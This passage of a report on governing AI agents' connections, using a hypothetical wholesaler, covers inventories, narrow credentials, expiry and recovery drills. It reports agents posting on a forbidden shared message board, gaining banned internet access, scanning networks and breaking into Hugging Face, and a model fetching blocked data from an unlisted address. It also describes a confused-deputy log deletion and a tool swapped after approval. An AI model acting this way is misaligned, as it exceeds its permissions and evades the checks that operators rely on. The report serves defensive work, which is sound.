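The same process could make recovery harder. If a grid operator no longer employs people who can balance the load by hand, stopping the agent won't restore the service. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar loss of human influence through gradual dependence, which need not begin with a disaster. If many organizations buy their agents from the same few suppliers, all four conditions could become more common for the same reason, so multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would give the wrong estimate of the danger.

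Evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Companies are connecting more agents, and some have reduced human approval, as employees said AWS did before the Cost Explorer outage. The later steps are mostly predictions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for one step toward catastrophe as evidence for the whole sequence. An accident has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and recovery has to fail. Each of these needs its own evidence. They set a higher standard for claims about human extinction, because people live in many places and could adapt to a very severe disaster.

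#### Why the damage might stay limited

Operators of dangerous systems have long experience in preventing errors from spreading. Industrial plants, for example, use automatic limits that apply regardless of what a controller orders. Shah and colleagues note that an AI system for cooling data centers used a shield, among other measures, to stay within safe limits. They also note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

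The record of accidents so far supports the same conclusion, though it can't rule out rare catastrophes. If none of the 184 incidents with realized harm in the Agent Incident Registry was catastrophic, and they were a random sample, the true share of catastrophes among such incidents could still be as high as 3/184, or about 1.6%. The real limit is probably lower, because many small accidents go unreported while a catastrophe would be hard to hide. But the record comes mostly from a period when agents had little authority over vital systems, so it is weak evidence of what will happen if they get more.

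Separating systems limits accidents only if the systems are really separate, and Anthropic's tests showed that people can be wrong about this. Operators of critical systems usually check more carefully than other companies, but a new agent can connect systems they had kept apart for years. A hospital or grid operator that relies on separation to keep accidents small needs to try crossing the boundary with the agent's access, and to try again after each new integration.

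## Finding, limiting and retiring an agent's connections

Prevention starts with a list of the agent's connections, because a company can't test boundaries after an integration it doesn't know about, or narrow a credential or retire a data feed it hasn't found. The order of the steps below is a judgement, as no study seems to have compared alternatives. A company that finds something plainly dangerous along the way, such as an unused key to its live database, should revoke it immediately.

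### List what is running and name an owner

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's IT manager sends every department a questionnaire about AI tools. The replies describe the sales assistant and nine of its data sources. Nobody mentions the nightly job that copies supplier contracts, because the engineer who built it has changed jobs and the purchasing department thinks it stopped when the chatbot was shut down.

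The company could find the job in its own records. The file server's log shows an account that opens every contract at two o'clock each morning, and the cloud bill includes a search store that costs a few dollars a month. The technology publisher O'Reilly recommends starting with records companies already keep, such as account records, logs from laptops and servers, and cloud inventories. But a free service never appears on a bill, and a month of logs can miss a job that runs once a quarter.

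Records show that a connection exists but rarely include the reason for it. A questionnaire is more useful after the manager has checked the records and can ask what would break if a particular account stopped working.

Each item also needs an owner who can answer that question next year. A named person is easier to hold responsible than a team, but people leave. The wholesaler could therefore name a person and have the personnel department report departures to whoever keeps the list. Iyer argues that the dependencies between teams also need owners, such as the point where one team's system relies on another's output. At the wholesaler, one person may own the assistant and another the order system, while nobody owns the "test" connection between them, so that connection should have its own entry in the list.

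The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Denying access keeps the registry accurate, because the owner of an unlisted agent soon complains. But it could also stop the wholesaler's month-end invoices. A cautious administrator might only log unlisted keys for the first two months, find their owners, and then start blocking. The registry should also include data feeds, since the contract job is not an agent and might otherwise be missing.

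If each scan finds as many unlisted connections as the last, the registry isn't keeping up. A scan that finds none is harder to interpret, because it may be covering the wrong places. The IT manager can test the scan by having a colleague set up a harmless unlisted connection and seeing whether the next scan finds it.

### Narrow what each credential permits

An agent can borrow the permissions of the person using it or have its own. An agent that borrows a clerk's permissions can't open a contract that the clerk can't open, but it can do everything the clerk can, including things it never needs to do. When an administrator uses it, it has an administrator's permissions, as Kiro apparently did before the Cost Explorer outage. Borrowing also doesn't work for a job that runs at night without a user.

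An agent with its own account can have less access than any of its users, and an administrator can cut it off without affecting anyone else. But people can then use the agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a "confused deputy". In one of their examples, a malicious employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. This can also happen without malice. A new clerk at the wholesaler could ask about margins and receive a confidential price.

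The wholesaler could avoid most of both problems by requiring every action to pass two checks. The assistant's own account would allow it only to read orders and change delivery dates, and the order system would also check that the clerk making the request may do the same. The assistant then couldn't change prices, even for a clerk with permission to do so, or open an order for a clerk without access to it. In Ma and colleagues' simulated company, attaching an employee's permissions to each request stopped the leaks, which is some experimental support for the check on the user.

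It is also hard to decide how much the agent's own account should be allowed to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, but leave the question open. An administrator could start with almost no permissions and add more as errors appear. This is safer, but someone may be tempted after every error to issue a broader token, as happened on Railway's help forum. The administrator could instead start with the present permissions and remove those that the logs show the agent doesn't use. This interrupts less work but may remove a permission the agent needs only at the end of the year.

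For the wholesaler's assistant, the second method is probably enough at first. If three months of logs show that it reads orders and changes dates but has never legitimately deleted an order, the administrator can remove the permission to delete. A clerk who needs to clear out test orders can ask a person to do it.

Refused requests help show whether a scope is right. Many refusals of ordinary work suggest that the scope is too narrow and that people will soon look for a way around it. If no requests are refused, the scope may be right, or it may permit everything. The administrator can test this on a made-up order by using the agent's credential to try an action that should be refused.

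### Review each addition against everything the agent can reach

When the wholesaler's web team added a tool for posting to the public tracking page, it reviewed only that tool. A better review would pair the new action with each of the assistant's 12 sources. The reviewer can write each pair as a sentence, such as "the assistant posts the drivers' notes on a page that anyone with the link can open." Reading all 12 would take perhaps half an hour, and the reviewer should see from this one that there is a problem to resolve before approving the tool.

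Raftari similarly concludes from the 2026 break-ins by AI agents that controls that seem acceptable separately can leave a harmful path when combined, so reviewers should test everything an agent can reach instead of listing its tools. Booth and colleagues ask who decides, when an agent gains a new source, how sensitive its combined data has become and whether a user may see an answer that draws on all of it.

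The 66 pairs of sources are too many to review by hand for each new action. A checking program like the one Doshi and colleagues proposed could do this faster, but its labels can go out of date. Somebody may have labelled the drivers' notes "internal" before drivers began writing gate codes in them.

The wholesaler could also give the new tool to a separate agent. Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), notes that when agents specialize, a company can set each one's tools and permissions separately. A posting agent that can read only order numbers and delivery dates can't look up a gate code. The sales assistant could still pass it one in a message, so the link between them should accept only an order number and a date, with no free text.

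A supplier may alter a tool, or a model's developer may update the model, without anyone at the wholesaler requesting it, so no one reviews the change. Iyer argues that teams therefore need a way to detect changes as well as a record of the ones they make themselves.

Wang and colleagues tested one such detector in their ROGUE-AI replications, using an MCP tool that changed after a user had approved it. When the approval depended on the tool's name, the change caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it depended on a hash of the tool's description (a short code that changes if the text does), the change caused no harm in 16 sessions. An attacker made the change in this test, but the check would also detect an honest supplier's update to the description. It would miss a change to the tool's code that left the description alone.

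IMDA also recommends managing small changes so that they don't have an outsized effect, especially in complex systems. If reviewers have approved every addition for a year without asking for a change, the review has probably become a formality. If the inventory scan finds tools that no reviewer has seen, people are bypassing the review.

### Give feeds and credentials an end date

A connection with an end date stops unless someone asks to keep it, so a forgotten one won't run indefinitely. If the contract job had needed renewal every six months, it would probably have ended soon after the purchasing department dropped the chatbot. But a connection people still need can stop too. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by warning owners a month ahead, setting expiry for a weekday morning, and disabling the connection for a few weeks before deleting it.

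The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing an agent's permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is finished. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners by the identity vendor CyberArk, in which only 1% had fully introduced such temporary access for privileged accounts. In a survey by another vendor, Delinea, 74% of organizations said that programs and agents needed permanent access to keep services running. Both companies sell products for managing access, so the figures may overstate the problem, but administrators' fear of an outage is reasonable.

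Expiry dates don't help if owners renew every connection without thought. Somebody renewed Microsoft's exposed storage token by extending its expiry date to 2051. The wholesaler can ask for a one-sentence reason for each renewal and limit each one to a year. It should worry if owners renew every connection on the list within a few minutes.

#### What retiring four sources achieves

Suppose the wholesaler finds that nobody can say why the assistant still needs four of its 12 sources: the supplier contracts, an old price list, a duplicate of the delivery policy, and a feed from a discontinued showroom. The assistant can take six kinds of action, so retiring these sources reduces the number of source-to-action paths from 72 to 48. If each path independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful falls from about 52% to about 38% (1 − 0.99^48).

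The benefit depends on whether the danger comes from the sources or the actions. If only the sources can be dangerous, each with a 1% chance, the chance of any harmful path falls from about 11% to 8%. If the danger comes only from badly set up actions, the chance stays at about 6%, but a bad action creates eight harmful paths instead of twelve. The number of source pairs falls more sharply, from 66 to 28.

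These percentages treat all sources alike, which is unrealistic. Removing the supplier contracts probably does more good than removing the other three sources together. Removing old sources also causes little disruption, because by definition nobody has a use for them.

#### Testing that data disappears

Stopping the contract job would leave its last copy in the search store, so the store needs an end date too.

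For feeds that stay, the data engineer can use two invented documents to test how quickly deletions and permission changes take effect. Each document contains a detail that appears nowhere else, such as the price of a "Quillfeather walnut bench". The engineer waits until an ordinary employee's account can find both documents through the assistant, then deletes one and restricts the other to the finance director. The test needs both because some connectors handle deletions and permission changes differently. The engineer records how long each document remains available to the ordinary account.

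The engineer should search the store directly as well as ask the assistant. The assistant may not mention a document that it could still retrieve, so an answer that omits it is weak evidence that the document is gone. The test is also worth repeating after any change to the connector. A document that remains in the store past the company's chosen limit, perhaps one day, is a sign that the feed is failing.

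A stricter design checks the original folder's permissions whenever someone searches. New restrictions then apply immediately, but searches are slower and may fail when the folder's system is down. The wholesaler might use this design for contracts and personnel records, and accept a day's delay in applying new restrictions to delivery policies.

### Separate test from live systems, and guard what can't be undone

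The wholesaler's connection was labelled "test" but led to live orders. Separate credentials would have been much better protection than a label. If the live order system had rejected the test credential, the redirected connection would have produced an error in March, and the engineer would have had to give it a live credential deliberately. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping live credentials in an account that the agent can't use. Full separation takes more work, since someone has to maintain a second system and fill it with realistic invented data.

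Telling an agent not to use a connection is a weak substitute for removing it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt part of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They gave half the agents a task they couldn't finish without a missing key, and made a shared message board available. Even when a rule prohibited messages to other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted on the board. The researchers conclude that test environments shouldn't contain shared services.

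The administrator can check the separation by trying to reach the live system from the test agent's machine, ideally with a script that runs every night. If any attempt succeeds, the separation has failed.

#### How well the defences worked

Some agents have to change live data, so the wholesaler also needs protection against mistakes that separation can't prevent. Wang and colleagues ran about half of their replications with defences taken from incident reports or vendors' fixes. The table shows the share of sessions that ended in harm across the five models. The last column covers sessions in which the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get past the defence.

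| Defence | Sessions with harm | Harm after changing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 0% to 28% | 0 or 3 of 3 sessions, depending on the model |
| Checks on tools, such as narrow credentials and spending caps | 2% to 5% | 10% to 43% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 27 for each model | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0% | 0% to 17% |

Without a defence, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but that range covers all replications, including those with no defended version. The defences seem to help, though the table can't show exactly how much.

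The last column matters for accidents too. One check blocked web addresses that a site listed as closed to automated visitors. When the researchers put the same data at an address missing from the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. A check like this covers only the cases its author thought of, and an agent trying to finish a task may come across another, so removing a permission is safer than blocking particular ways of using it.

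Confirmation has the best result in the table, but the evidence is limited. No harm occurred in 27 sessions, which puts the upper limit on a model's true rate of harm at about 11%. That limit could be higher because the sessions include repeated runs of the same replications. The simulated user also approved only actions that the task had asked for and never became tired or distracted.

Confirmation also made GPT-5.6-luna less useful. It completed its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without a defence (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited for an answer or that the user refused a necessary step. The other four models completed 63% to 81% of their tasks with confirmation and 51% to 66% without, but those figures come from different mixtures of replications, so they don't show that confirmation made the models more capable. With data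 tracking, GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 18 of 27 sessions (67%), so tracking looks attractive where a company can build it.

#### When people stop reading

Users get tired, and a clerk who approves dozens of changes a day may stop reading them. IMDA regards this as a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regularly checking that the oversight still works.

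Telukunta and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect oversight to fail, based on the Law of Requisite Variety. Under this principle from cybernetics, a controller needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. As agents multiply, their behaviour becomes too varied for a few reviewers to handle, so programs have to deal with routine cases while people set the limits. The argument is plausible, but the variety of an agent's behaviour is hard to measure, so a company can't easily use it to decide how many reviewers it needs.

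The content of an approval request also matters. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* summarizes the official advice as keeping requests "contextual and digestible". In the wholesaler's case, the order system should write the confirmation message, because the assistant's only information about the connection is its name, "test". A clerk is more likely to notice the mistake when the message reads "delete 400 live orders, 212 of them due this week" than when it reads "delete test orders?"

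IMDA's updated framework suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Suppose clerks rejected 3% of requests in January and typically took nine seconds to answer, but by June they reject none and typically answer in one second. They have probably stopped reading the requests, although the assistant may also have improved. The wholesaler can tell the difference by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong request about an invented order and counting how many clerks catch it.

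The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Judging by the Cost Explorer outage, the company also has to limit which employees can turn off the approval requirement.

#### Safeguards that add connections

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls", several independent monitoring systems, and a second agent that checks new tasks. They also warn that agents often have tightly coupled parts, so small incompatibilities can make the whole system fail. The two positions are in tension because Perrow's warning about safeguards applies to every added layer.

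Even a confirmation screen could cause a small accident at the wholesaler. Suppose the assistant changes a delivery date, then waits for the clerk's approval to email the customer. The clerk is at lunch, so the email isn't sent, and the customer takes the afternoon off work for a delivery that isn't coming. Asking for a single approval for both steps before doing either would prevent this.

Perrow's warning is a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but the ROGUE-AI results are good evidence that some are worth having. The wholesaler should generally prefer safeguards that remove something, such as the permission to delete, because they add no new parts. A delay before a deletion takes effect adds little complexity and doesn't require anyone's attention. Approval and monitoring agents make the most sense for the remaining risks.

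### Rehearse recovery and record near misses

A company can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it. PocketOS had to fall back on a copy three months old, and TV4's backup failed when it was needed. Telukunta and colleagues recommend fault-injection drills, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure to see whether the protections work. Running a drill in a live system gives the most realistic result but can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Restoring a backup into a separate system is enough for most companies.

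In its first rehearsal, the wholesaler deletes every order from a copy of its order system and times the recovery. The managers had assumed it would take an hour, but it takes five, and the restored data lacks everything entered since midnight. The only employee who knows the backup password is on holiday for the first two hours. Just discussing the recovery plan would not have revealed these problems.

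Restoring the orders may not undo the harm. If the assistant changed delivery dates, the warehouse may have loaded the wrong lorries before anyone noticed. Iyer points out that recovery has to include other teams that have already acted on a system's output. The wholesaler's plan should therefore list everyone who relies on the order data, including the carriers and customers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well, but this does not repair the data the agent changed.

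Staff also need to be able to work without the assistant. IMDA warns that employees can lose their skills when agents take over their tasks, and that this threatens the business if the agents stop working. The wholesaler could have clerks reschedule deliveries by hand for the last hour of each rehearsal.

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong. Examples include a deletion that someone cancelled during the delay, a wrong request that a clerk refused, and an expired key that a program still tried to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing reviews of cases in which a safeguard intervened or a person refused an action. Near misses are especially useful to a small company. The wholesaler may have no accidents in a year and so learn little about its risk, but it could use 40 near misses to find which connections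 to repair.

Recorded warnings do little good unless someone with the power to stop the work sees them together. According to Raftari, OpenAI staff had noticed by late May 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board and had gained forbidden internet access. On 27 June, monitoring detected agents scanning for open network services, but the tests continued. After an outage, staff revoked credentials and removed a compromised system. They then resumed testing before anyone had considered the warnings together, and in July agents broke into Hugging Face.

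Each near-miss record should name the agent and the connection, say what prevented the harm and whether that protection was intentional, and include a change with an owner and a date. If a clerk caught the problem only by happening to glance at the screen, the next clerk may miss it. If the same near miss appears three times without a change, the records aren't serving their purpose. A sudden fall in reports while the assistant's workload grows may mean that employees fear blame.

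### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

Official guidance on agents ranges from open questions to long lists of recommendations, and NIST's is the least finished. The paper by Booth and colleagues names existing standards that companies could adapt, including OAuth, for granting limited access, and SCIM, for creating and removing accounts automatically. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's current page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, a centre within NIST, uses "SI", short for Super Intelligence, where the paper used "AI". NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and still invites more, but it has not yet published its planned practice guide with worked examples.

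In the meantime, NIST advises companies to build on existing identity standards, because many of the problems with agents are decades-old problems in identity management. This advice is sensible for accounts and keys but less helpful for forgotten document feeds, because Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches stored documents and gives the results to a model.

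The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners offer much more specific advice, which is also the most cautious. They say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that changes customers' orders may already exceed that limit. IMDA accepts a wider range of uses and describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to observing afterwards. It revised its framework using feedback from more than 60 companies, which probably makes its advice more practical but doesn't show that the advice works.

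| Step | Specific official advice | Evidence that it prevents accidents |
|---|---|---|
| List connections and owners | Australian Signals Directorate: compare a registry with live agents | Scans show that lists are incomplete, but no test measures the effect on accidents |
| Narrow scopes | Australian Signals Directorate: minimal permissions and a separate identity for each agent | Simulations of tool checks and of attaching users' permissions |
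| Review additions | IMDA: manage small changes | One simulation of a changed tool, otherwise argument |
| Set end dates and test deletion | Australian Signals Directorate: credentials that expire with the job | Cases of old copies and keys, but no test of the remedy |
| Separate systems and guard actions | Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA: human approval of high-impact actions | Simulations with and without a shared database, and with confirmation |
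| Rehearse and record | Australian Signals Directorate: ways to return to a good version, and review of refused actions | Individual cases of failed backups and missed warnings |

The evidence is strongest for narrowing scopes, separating systems and guarding actions, but even that evidence comes almost entirely from simulations. The other steps rest mainly on judgement. The inventory is still necessary, because an administrator can't narrow a credential without knowing that it exists. The gap in guidance is most serious for deleted and restricted data, because the six agencies' guidance doesn't explain how to remove it from a search index and NIST's project excludes that kind of system. Until there is guidance on this, the wholesaler can easily test whether its own feeds work by using its two invented documents.
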